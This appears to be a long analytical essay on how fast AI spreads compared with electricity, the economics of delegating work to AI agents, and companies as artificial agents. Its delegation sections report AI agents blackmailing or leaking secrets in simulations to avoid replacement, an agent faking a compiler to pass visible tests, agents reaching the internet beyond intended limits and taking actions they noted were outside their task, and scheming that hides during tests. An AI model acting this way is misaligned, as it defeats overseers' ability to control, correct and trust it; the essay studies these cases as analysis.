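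Factory motors make a convenient example. Suppose their share was 5% in 1899 and 50% in 1919. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters went from 1/19 to 1, and on this curve the logarithm of that ratio rises by r each year. So r = ln(19)/20, or about 0.147. The curve then predicts 81% for 1929, and Devine's figure is about 78%. Changing r while keeping the same start moves the date of half adoption a long way:

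| Speed r (per year) | Half adoption | Share in 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.074 (half as fast) | 1939 | 32% |
| 0.147 (fitted to the motors) | 1919 | 81% |
| 0.294 (twice as fast) | 1909 | over 99% |

The fit is good, but r measures how fast electricity spread without explaining why. The price of electricity, the age of the factories and the cost of labour all affected its value of 0.147. Anyone who expects AI to spread faster than electricity is predicting a higher r, and needs to explain which of the delays that slowed electricity no longer applies. The formula also assumes that everyone eventually adopts the technology, which early data can't confirm.

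### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known case that the old delays remain is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked together at Princeton. It describes today's AI as a tool that people can control, and predicts that the large economic effects will take decades even if the models keep improving quickly. It recommends that governments treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies and invest in resilience, meaning many separate defences across society, rather than rely on keeping AI in a few hands.

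Narayanan and Kapoor think a "normal" technology can have large effects. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that the essay's second sentence compares AI to electricity. They don't expect the technology to hit a wall either, and they said that readers who came round to their view after GPT-5, a disappointing release, had misunderstood it. Their central causal claim is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI. They admit that this sounds almost tautological to people who agree with it. That makes the claim hard to test, but people can measure how long each stage takes.

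They expect the longest delays where mistakes do the most harm. Their earlier work listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old, partly because simple models are easier to check. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Safety also slowed self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because developers could not let a half-trained car learn on busy roads. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could learn by playing against itself, and became better at chess than any human after a few hours.

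Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the comparison with older technologies fails in one respect. A household that wanted the internet in the 1990s had to buy a computer first, and could learn gradually as prices fell. AI companies can add a new capability overnight to a product that hundreds of millions of people already have. For example, Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents, which act without waiting for a prompt, are now on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces.

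Narayanan and Kapoor think this speeds up adoption only slightly, because people still have to learn new habits and organisations still have to change. Switching on an agent is like connecting a factory to a power line. In a footnote they concede more, saying that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

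### What the authors of AI 2027 reply

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, which had published AI 2027 two weeks before their essay. AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. The reply first considers who sets the pace of adoption. It says that hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most careful customers, whereas the social network X released an untested update of its AI, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took Grok down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions.

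People in cautious professions also start using AI without any official decision. AI Futures cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such figures with an American Medical Association survey, in which most doctors used AI but often for mundane tasks, such as transcribing notes. About 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys asked about different things, so they could both be accurate. They do show that doctors can bring AI into a hospital on their phones, which was not possible with electric motors.

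There is a similar dispute about time spent using AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign of shallow use. The AI Futures reply argues that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session. That is a fair point about single decisions, but productivity across an economy depends on how much work changes, and the hours are relevant to that.

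A more fundamental reply is that AI may do the reorganising itself. An electric motor could not design a single-storey factory or persuade a town council to change its rules, but an AI might draw up the new workflow, write the software for it, train the staff and prepare the regulatory filings. AI Futures adds that current models fit easily into offices because they resemble people in some ways, so a lawyer can consult one as she would a paralegal. It expects superintelligence to overcome the remaining obstacles, including by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

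Better advice would plausibly shorten some delays but not others. Factory owners in 1900 lacked a good design for an electric factory, and a clever adviser could have supplied one much sooner. But Narayanan and Kapoor also mention American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. It is widely understood that modernising it would be worthwhile, so the obstacle is getting many parties to act together. It is much less clear that better advice would help with that.

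AI Futures' other main reply is that the adopters that matter most in its scenario are the AI companies themselves, then governments and armed forces, rather than the wider economy. AI companies are expert users, face little regulation and can try a new model on the day it is ready. If AI speeds up their research, capabilities could leap ahead while most businesses are only starting to adopt AI. This is the best objection to taking reassurance from electricity's slow spread, because slow adoption in hospitals would not slow an AI company down. Research has its own delays, such as waiting for chips and for experiments to finish. Better AI might shorten these delays, but by how much is an open question.

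The Hugging Face attack supports part of this objection, because it happened during a test, before anyone had deployed the agents for customers. So at least some risks come from development, regardless of adoption elsewhere.

The 2026 critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer "this is continuous with past technologies" from "impacts arrive gradually", since impacts might be gradual only at first. This is a fair warning, because even a steep logistic curve is shallow at the beginning.

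### What the adoption figures measure

The number of weekly ChatGPT users is the most quoted evidence of rapid adoption. OpenAI's published totals, as listed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), rose from 200 million in August 2024 to 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026. This growth makes Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier objection out of date. They had argued that early enthusiasm had worn off, since the product had gone from 100 million users to only 200 million in a year. In December OpenAI also claimed more than 100 million paying customers, about one for every twelve weekly users.

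Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the weekly figure counts people, not searches. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe that week counts as much as a programmer who uses it all day. The figure is strong evidence of access and curiosity, but little evidence of how work has changed.

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Until November 2025, it asked whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Bureau then changed this to "in any of its business functions", which added marketing and administration. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the new wording raised measured adoption from about 10% to 17%, so that jump should not be read as growth.

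Growth since then has been steady. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that reprints the Census data, shows the share of firms using AI rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The Bureau then changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, and the share was 25.0% at the start of November. Firms' own plans have predicted AI use well. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that just over 20% of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and the June surveys found 20.6% and 21.7%.

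About 41% of firms with 250 or more employees use AI, a much higher share than among smaller firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports a higher figure based on payments, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product by September. The payment data appear to come from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, and its customers may not be typical.

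If the Census figures followed a logistic curve towards universal use, r would be about 0.5 a year, more than three times the rate for factory motors, and half of all firms would be using AI around the end of 2028. But the two sets of figures measure different things. The motor figures give the share of machine power that came from electricity, whereas a firm can answer yes to the Census question if its marketing department used a chatbot for one leaflet. A fair comparison would need the share of a firm's work that depends on AI, which no survey here measures.

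Goldman Sachs came closer with a survey of 2,473 small businesses that had been through its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The owners were not a random sample and were probably keener on new methods than most. The history of the electric motor would lead us to expect this gap, since factories installed motors before they changed their layouts.

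### Profits, productivity and code

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for 1.5 hours a week on average. They expected it to have more effect over the next three years, but to raise productivity by only 1.4%. These are executives' impressions, and executives could easily miss a small gain.

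McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, shows the same gap in larger companies. The share of firms with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. But only 37% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, no more than the year before. Profit can miss some of the benefit of AI, because competition can pass that benefit on to customers or use it up. In legal services, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that both sides in a dispute can use AI to produce more work for each other.

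AI should face the fewest outside obstacles in software, since programmers adopted it early and the product needs no factory. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported the results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*.

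Gwern's argument about human overseers helps to explain the gap. Suppose each release takes a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, such as testing, review and deciding what to build. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by 30%, coding must originally have taken about 36% of the time. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. This calculation is rough, because more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding, but it shows how a huge improvement in one task can lead to a much smaller increase in what reaches customers.

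AI can also create new delays. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced code much faster, but only for a while. Their code also became more complex and drew more warnings from error-checking software, and these problems slowed later work.

### Which delays AI might remove

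Much of what slows a technology down lies outside it, and in this respect the comparison between AI and electricity holds. Businesses have adopted AI widely but reorganised little. The software studies found the same kind of delay in an industry that had no factory shafts to replace, and better models alone did not remove it. Forecasts of economic change based on test scores or the number of ChatGPT users leave out reorganisation, the stage that took factories longest.

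The dates are a much weaker guide. The history of the electric motor doesn't imply that AI needs forty years, because several causes of the earlier delay are missing. Firms can rent AI by the month, they don't have to demolish a building to use it, and the product improves without the customer replacing it. It is still unclear whether AI will remove the remaining delays, since the surveys mostly describe people who have fitted it into existing routines. If AI were doing the reorganising, software releases should start to catch up with the amount of code, and more firms should report full integration and higher profits. These figures would come too late to serve as a warning that an AI company had automated its own research, because that could happen while the Census Bureau was still recording simple uses of AI, such as producing leaflets.

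## Employees: what the economics of delegation says about AI

A firm that reorganises its work around AI agents has to hand whole jobs over to them, as it does with employees. Economists call whoever delegates the work the principal, and they have long studied what happens when the principal can't see everything the hired agent does. Employees can slack off, and fund managers can put their own commissions before their clients' interests. Firms still delegate almost everything, because pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal usually keep the losses tolerable. Whether the same methods would work on AI agents depends on why they work on people.

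### The hidden-effort model

Suppose an owner hires an agent to run a project. The agent can work hard or coast. Hard work raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, but the agent dislikes it as much as losing 4 in pay. The owner sees only whether the project succeeds. The agent judges uncertain pay by its average, has no other offer, and has no savings to pay a fine with, so pay can't be negative.

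A flat wage gives this person no reason to work hard. The owner therefore offers a bonus b for success. Hard work then brings the hired agent 0.9b − 4 on average, and coasting brings 0.5b. Hard work is at least as attractive when

0.9b − 4 ≥ 0.5b, so b ≥ 4 / (0.9 − 0.5) = 10.

With a bonus of 10, the hired agent's expected pay is 9. Effort costs the agent 4, which leaves 5. This 5 is the agency rent, the amount an agent earns above the cost of effort and the next-best option because the owner can't observe everything. An owner who could watch the work would pay only 4.

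The rent of 5 is also what the hired agent would expect from coasting, since half of all projects succeed even when the agent coasts. Competition doesn't remove it. If a rival offered to do the job for a bonus of 9, hard work would raise the rival's expected pay by only 3.6, so the owner could predict that the rival would coast. A fine would remove the rent, but only if the agent had enough savings to pay it. With a payment of 5 for success and a fine of 5 for failure, hard work is still worthwhile, and expected pay falls to 4.

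When effort is hidden, worthwhile work can also go undone. If success is worth 20 to the owner, hard work adds 8 to the expected value and costs 4. But the owner would have to pay 9 to get it, so the owner accepts low effort.

Supervision lowers the cost. If an inspector catches coasting half the time and cancels the bonus, coasting earns only 0.25b on average, so the necessary bonus falls to about 6.2 and the rent to about 1.5. The threat of dismissal can have a similar effect when the job lasts, because an employee who earns a rent would lose it if dismissed.

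### What the terms become for an AI agent

The arithmetic applies only to a hired agent who bears the cost of effort and wants the pay. Each term has some counterpart in an AI agent, but most of the counterparts function differently.

| Term | Human employee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of effort | Tiredness and lost leisure, which the employee bears | Compute, which the user or the AI company pays for |
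| Pay | Money the employee can spend | No wage; a reward in training changes the system and gives it nothing to spend |
| Outside option | Another job | None that it can choose, since people decide where it runs |
| Dismissal | Loss of income and standing | Shutdown or replacement, a loss only to a system with aims that running would serve |
| Ability to pay fines | Limited by savings | None, unless the law lets it own assets |

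The difference in the first row alone removes the usual reason for low effort, because an AI agent doesn't get tired, and for many models the user can choose how much "reasoning effort" to buy. The hidden-effort model could still apply if compute took the place of money. An AI agent that secretly used some of its user's compute for its own purposes would be collecting a rent. But this assumes that the system has such purposes, which depends on how it was trained and can't be inferred from the economics.

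The problem of hidden information applies to AI much better. Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, examine what a firm doesn't know when it adopts a language model. Before adoption, the firm is like someone buying a used car, because it can't see what the model has learned. It can screen models with standard tests or rely on a model card, the developer's description of the model. After adoption, the firm can't see everything the model does, so it has to check the output, much as a board monitors its managers.

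When someone sells a used car, a warranty is a believable signal of quality because it would cost the seller of a bad car a lot of money. A model card takes roughly as much work to write whether the model is good or bad, so the buyer learns little from it unless somebody else can check it.

### Do pay and threats change what AI systems do?

In late 2023, a social media post suggested that chatbots gave better answers when promised a tip, and the idea spread. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested promises of $1 to $1,000 on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) was a much broader test. It gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and counting the zeros in a table. Each model tried each task 20 times under each set of instructions.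 Some instructions promised pay for every correct answer, some asked the model to behave like a human participant, and the control did neither.

Neither the promises nor the request to act human had a detectable effect. Without any promise, the models averaged 100% on addition, 94% on letter decoding, 27% on counting zeros and 25% on Sudoku. The addition score couldn't rise, and the low scores probably reflect the models' ability more than their effort. The researchers had also set the reasoning effort to "high" wherever a model offered that choice, which left less room for a promise to increase effort. The result counts against the idea that current models hold back work until they are paid. It doesn't show how a system would respond to compute or money that it could keep and use.

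AI models also differ from employees in how their work is priced. The cost of compute sets the price, and a model doesn't need a wage to persuade it to take the job. Belotti and colleagues assumed that a person would earn 25 cents for each correct answer, which they consider a low estimate of typical online rates. The two most accurate models made 20 attempts at a task for less than 25 cents on average.

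*Artificial Effort* did not test threats, but a group game gives some evidence on punishment. Players decide how many tokens to contribute, and in one version they can punish one another. Among people, the option to punish raised contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens. In simulations in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), it lowered AI agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. The punishment an AI agent received in one round also barely predicted how much it dealt out in the next, whereas human players often retaliate.

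Threatening to replace an AI agent can make its behaviour worse. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report on simulated workplaces in which an AI was about to lose its position. In at least some cases, models from every developer tested blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These situations were artificial, with few ways out, and they don't show how often such behaviour occurs in real use. But the hidden-effort model rules it out entirely, because the hired agent can only work or coast, and the threat of dismissal can only make the agent work harder. An AI agent with access to the company's email has other options, including blackmail and leaks.

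### When only part of the work is measured

The owner in the example wanted one thing and could measure it. Most jobs have several parts, and some are much easier to measure than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that strong incentives can do harm in such jobs. Its leading example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and teaching writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test.

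When two parts of a job draw on the same attention, rewarding one takes effort away from the other. Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours on tested skills and t₂ hours on everything else, and only the total, t₁ + t₂, determines how tiring the job is. If pay rises by α for every hour of t₁, then moving an hour from t₂ to t₁ earns the teacher α more and is no more tiring, so even a small α leads the teacher to spend all the hours on tested skills.

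Suppose that education is worth t₁ × t₂ to the school, where t₁ and t₂ are the hours a teacher spends on tested and untested skills, so that each kind of teaching is useless without the other. A teacher on a flat wage is willing to work eight hours and doesn't mind how they are divided. Four hours of each gives a value of 16. With a bonus for test scores, the same teacher works ten hours but spends them all on tested skills, so the value falls to zero despite the extra work.

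Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when one task can be measured well. The harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives should be on the other parts that compete with it for the worker's attention. This helps explain why a freelance writer may earn a fee per word while a reporter on the same paper draws a salary. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

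Reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended work, is very close to this. Developers can score some parts of a task automatically, such as whether a program passes its tests. Other parts, such as whether the program will be easy to maintain, are hard to score. Training on the score shifts behaviour towards the measured parts, as a bonus does. The comparison holds even if the AI doesn't want money, get tired or fear dismissal, because training selects for higher scores and some ways of raising the score make the unmeasured parts worse.

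The economists' remedy, a fixed wage, transfers less well to AI. It works for employees because many people will do a decent job without a bonus, out of habit, pride or interest. Reinforcement learning with the same reward for every action would teach a model nothing. Developers can still train less heavily on a poor measure and rely more on what the model learned from human text, but they then lose some of the gains they wanted from reinforcement learning.

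### One measurement of reward hacking

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) separates measured from unmeasured work in 30 programming tasks. The tasks range from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads data files to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. AI agents receive a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A second set, which the agents never see, checks whether the features work together. For a database, for instance, the visible tests check searching, joining and grouping separately, and a hidden test combines all three. The specification already requires everything the hidden tests check, so a sound program should pass both sets.

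The measure of reward hacking is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones. Nearly all the AI agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but Anthropic's Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The gap grew with the size of the task. Among the larger gaps, at the 90th percentile, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap. In the most blatant case, an agent was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run, and instead wrote 2,900 lines that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

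Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too broad a definition. A programmer who tried to build a sound database but failed to make the parts fit would leave the same gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which suggests that lack of skill accounts for some of it. Lack of skill can't explain the fake compiler. But both cases cause the developer the same trouble, because the visible tests pass and nobody has time to read the code on a large project.

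### Hanson against Christiano

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described how this trouble might spread from one program to a whole society. Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as profit or fewer complaints to the police, but helps less with goals they can't, such as real security. In his scenario, AI systems get better at improving the measures over time, and the measures stop reflecting what people wanted. Police forces reduce complaints by creating a false sense of safety, and advisers persuade investors that their money is doing good. In a second part, some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake, and people eventually lose control.

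The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on delegation doesn't support this fear. He read Christiano as expecting agency failures to grow so much faster than the benefits of AI that people would end up worse off than without it. Hanson thought it more natural for losses to grow in proportion to the benefits. If AI did twice as much for us, we would lose about twice as much to imperfect delegation and still come out ahead. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results and hired agents who coordinate with one another. They haven't found that cleverer agents make it harder, other things being equal. Their theories usually assume that hired agents are perfectly rational, and the rents those agents gain are still modest. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers,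 and doubted that the child would do worse with abler ones.

The hidden-effort model partly supports him, because greater ability can move the rent in either direction:

| Hired agent | Success with hard work | Success when coasting | Bonus needed | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Better at the real work | 1.0 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Better at seeming to succeed | 0.9 | 0.7 | 20 | 14 |

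So the cleverness of AI systems doesn't settle the question by itself. Christiano's scenario requires them to get better at appearing to succeed faster than they get better at succeeding, and *SpecBench* points to a setting where apparent success already far exceeds actual success. The difficulties Hanson lists could be either milder or worse with AI. Copies of one model are easy to replace, which should keep rents down, but they may also coordinate easily, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

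There are two stronger reasons to doubt that this literature can settle the dispute. First, economists have written very few theories in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. When they assume perfect rationality, they usually assume it for both, so the modest rents that Hanson cites come from models in which the two reason equally well. Second, the results are brittle. A small change in what the principal can observe, or in how effort affects the outcome, can reverse the advice about the best contract, as the third row of the table suggests. The literature is therefore unlikely to give one general answer to how large AI agents' rents will be.

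The theories also nearly always assume that the principal knows every action open to the hired agent. Stories about AI accidents assume that the principal doesn't know them all. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine asked to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It invents a catalyst that does so, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. An economist could model an owner who doesn't know about the catalyst, but the disaster would follow directly from that assumption, and the model wouldn't help estimate how likely such surprises are. Hanson has answered that real employers are unaware of a great deal, and that economists would have added unawareness to their theories if it explained many real failures. His answer is reasonable for ordinary firms, but less reassuring for a system that can think of actions no employee has ever taken.

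Agency rent is also too narrow a measure of what people fear. Christiano has said that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. AI systems could collect ordinary ones and later use the resulting influence outside any job they were given. If a bodyguard saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer, his agency rent is still only what he was paid beyond what would make up for his effort and for turning down his next-best offer, so it leaves out the harm of the shooting. The same reply applies to Hanson's example of a young monarch. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle Richard, who governed for him as Lord Protector, took the throne. Richard's rent as Protector wouldn't measure that loss, though one case can't show that able ministers are usually dangerous.

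So Hanson is right that economics doesn't predict Christiano's catastrophe. But the lack of a prediction is only weak evidence against the catastrophe, because economists were mostly studying something else.

### Who fills the gaps in the instructions?

All the calculations so far depend on somebody enforcing the contract. Stuart Armstrong, who argued that tools tend to become agents, objected to Hanson that courts and police might be unable to enforce anything against a very capable AI. One answer is that nobody needs to take an AI to court, because developers shape its behaviour directly through training. Another is that people would stop using AI systems that broke their agreements, though this works only if people notice in time and are able to stop. Even perfect enforcement does not help if the contract fails to specify what the principal wanted.

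*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared rewards to contracts, a comparison LaCroix and Bengio later used. Neither a reward nor a contract can specify what to do in every situation, and people who try to write a complete contract end up with a long, strange document.

Delegation between people works anyway because social norms, reputation and the law cover what the contract leaves out. Suppose a removal firm agrees to empty a flat by noon. No clause forbids throwing furniture out of the window to save time, but the movers know that it would be wrong, other customers would hear about it, and a court would hold the firm responsible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers work out how to build AI that can connect its instructions to these outside norms and institutions, as people do.

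Language models have since supplied part of what they asked for. A model trained on a vast amount of human text can usually say what a reasonable person would have meant, which a simple program pursuing a numerical reward could not. But the movers don't only know the norm. It also affects what they do, through conscience, reputation or fear of a lawsuit. In the 2026 incidents, some AI agents recorded in their reasoning that an action was outside their task and then took it, so the problem wasn't ignorance of the rule. Courts can still punish the company that made or used the system, but this affects the AI agent only by giving people a reason to train and supervise it better.

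### Kolt's doubts and the case for mechanism design

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) accepts that AI agents raise the familiar problems of delegation, but doubts that the usual solutions will work. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user can't follow every step and hasn't specified which methods are acceptable.

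Kolt first questions the use of incentives to control AI agents. Employers use incentives to harness employees' self-interest, which an AI agent may lack. Developers might be able to build some in, but an AI agent that cared about its own resources would have the conflict of interest that the law of agency tries to control. Kolt also thinks incentives address the wrong problem, since human agents mostly cause harm by being disloyal, while AI agents often do so by being incompetent, as when a customer-service system misstates the company's refund policy.

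The findings on pay in *Artificial Effort* fit the first of these points. His contrast between disloyalty and incompetence does not cover the fake compiler in *SpecBench*. The AI agent skilfully produced what the tests rewarded, which was neither a lazy employee's trick nor an honest mistake. An agent can also be disloyal without being self-interested. Phelps and Ranson reported in *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023) that agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task, and that GPT-4 held more rigidly to its earlier training. Such an agent resembles a temporary worker who follows the staffing agency's rules when the client wants something else.

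Kolt argues that the speed or skill that leads people to use AI agents also makes those agents hard for people to monitor. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may have the same faults, and watching an AI agent does not by itself stop it. AI agents can also appoint other agents, which adds to the problem. Under the common law, a hired agent can generally appoint a subagent only if the principal appears to consent, or in an emergency when nobody can reach the principal. An AI agent can create subagents in seconds, and it is unclear which of them should report to the user.

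Rauba and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from many of the same facts. They study systems in which one AI supervises others, and argue that these systems have the two defining features of a principal-agent problem, hidden information and conflicting goals. Each AI agent sees material that the supervisor doesn't, nobody can fully read the agent's internal workings, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. Delegating also brings no gain if checking the work takes longer than doing it.

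They also describe scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that people did not intend, in economic terms. An AI agent that misbehaves now and hides it is a case of hidden action, like an employee who coasts. One that behaves well only until it has won trust and freedom is hiding what type of agent it is, much as a seller hides the faults of a bad car. Closer supervision after release helps with hidden action. When the agent's type is hidden, somebody has to learn what the system is like before giving it power, and an AI that can recognise a test may behave well just to pass it.

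Rauba and colleagues favour mechanism design as a remedy. This branch of economics designs rules that lead self-interested parties to choose what the designer wants. They answer the objection that language models aren't rational by saying that developers train the models to optimise, so the assumption of rationality fits them better than it fits people. But training a system to optimise a score doesn't guarantee that it will pursue a stable goal of its own, and a designer who doesn't know the system's goal can't work out what to offer it. Rauba and colleagues concede that it isn't clear what a contract with a language model would be, and they leave the design of actual incentives to future research.

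A mechanism, however, has two parts. Its payments and penalties work only on somebody who cares about them, but its limits on which outcomes are possible work on any system, whatever its goals. Holmstrom and Milgrom had already found that limits can take the place of incentives. They advise employers to restrict private business at work most tightly where performance is hardest to measure. A salesperson on commission can safely have more freedom than an official on a fixed salary, because the commission gives the salesperson a reason to return to the job.

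On that reasoning, an AI agent should have the least access to money, networks and other people's systems when its user can't judge the results. This is probably the most useful advice the economics of delegation has for people who use AI agents, who are often tempted to do the opposite and give an agent the most freedom on long, complicated jobs that nobody wants to supervise. But economists who study such restrictions assume that the restrictions will hold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face even though OpenAI had meant them to work without internet access.

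## Companies: are they already artificial agents with more than human powers?

The agents that reached Hugging Face worked as a group, sharing files and directing one another. People have centuries of experience with organised groups that pursue their own aims, and the company is the most familiar kind. Some writers conclude that companies are artificial agents humanity already lives with, but they disagree about what this implies for AI. Optimists say that companies can do things no person can and have not destroyed civilisation, so AI need not either. Others say that companies are the real danger, or that the laws that restrain companies could also restrain AI.

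### The case that companies are agents

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers starts from a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A corporation fits this definition, since it has goals, makes plans and spends resources on carrying them out. Kuipers thought the risk of robots taking over was very small and worried more about corporations, whose wealth and political influence might leave people in the position of dairy cows, which are in no danger of extinction but have no control over the farm.

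A large company is also a separate agent from the people in it. Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. The firing was a quarrel among managers, but Kuipers answers that companies make decisions through such quarrels, much as competing signals between nerve cells determine what a person does. He adds that a kind of natural selection favors companies that are good at gathering and protecting wealth, so those that last behave as though they had a drive to survive.

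The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more careful argument. On his definition, an intentional agent meets three conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
- It can act in pursuit of those goals in line with those beliefs.

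List argues that "Microsoft wants higher profits" is more than shorthand for what its managers want, because social scientists cannot do without the idea of a group agent. Economists explain what firms do by treating each one as a single agent that maximises profit, and some international relations theorists treat states the same way. If the best explanation of a thing's behaviour has to treat it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to think it is one. There is no such reason to think a crowd of pedestrians is an agent, because attributing beliefs and goals to the crowd doesn't help explain what it does.

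A company's decisions can differ from what most of its members want. Suppose a board of three agrees to launch a drug only if it is both safe and profitable. The first director thinks it is both. The second thinks it is safe but unprofitable, and the third thinks it is profitable but unsafe. If they vote separately on safety and profitability, each passes by two to one and the company launches the drug, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It could happen just as easily among AI agents, so a developer who has checked each agent separately still doesn't know what a group of them will do.

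However, List's conditions are easy to meet. Many animals and some robots meet them, so we can infer very little about how powerful or dangerous companies and AI systems are from the fact that both are agents in this sense.

### Why Yudkowsky denies that companies are superintelligent

A company can do more than one person partly because specialists can divide a job that nobody could master alone. Its records preserve some of the knowledge of people who have left, although Kuipers thinks most of a company's knowledge is in its members' minds and skills. Many people can also work at once, so a thousand clerks can check a thousand insurance claims in the time one clerk takes to check one. Yudkowsky grants all this in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could.

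A company's advantage over an individual mostly disappears when the work can't be divided among people. If a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it could have picked its strongest player, but its other employees would have added little, and it would probably have lost to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the World", a large number of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

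Simple arithmetic shows why adding employees helps a firm less than one might expect. Suppose a firm asks each of its n employees for an idea, and the quality of the ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two thirds score between 40 and 60. If the ideas are independent and the firm always picks the best one, the expected score of that idea is 50 + 10 × e(n), where e(n) is the expected highest value among n draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

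| People | e(n) | Expected score of the best idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 82 |

The last 900 people add only seven points. Even this is an overestimate, because it assumes that managers recognise the best idea.

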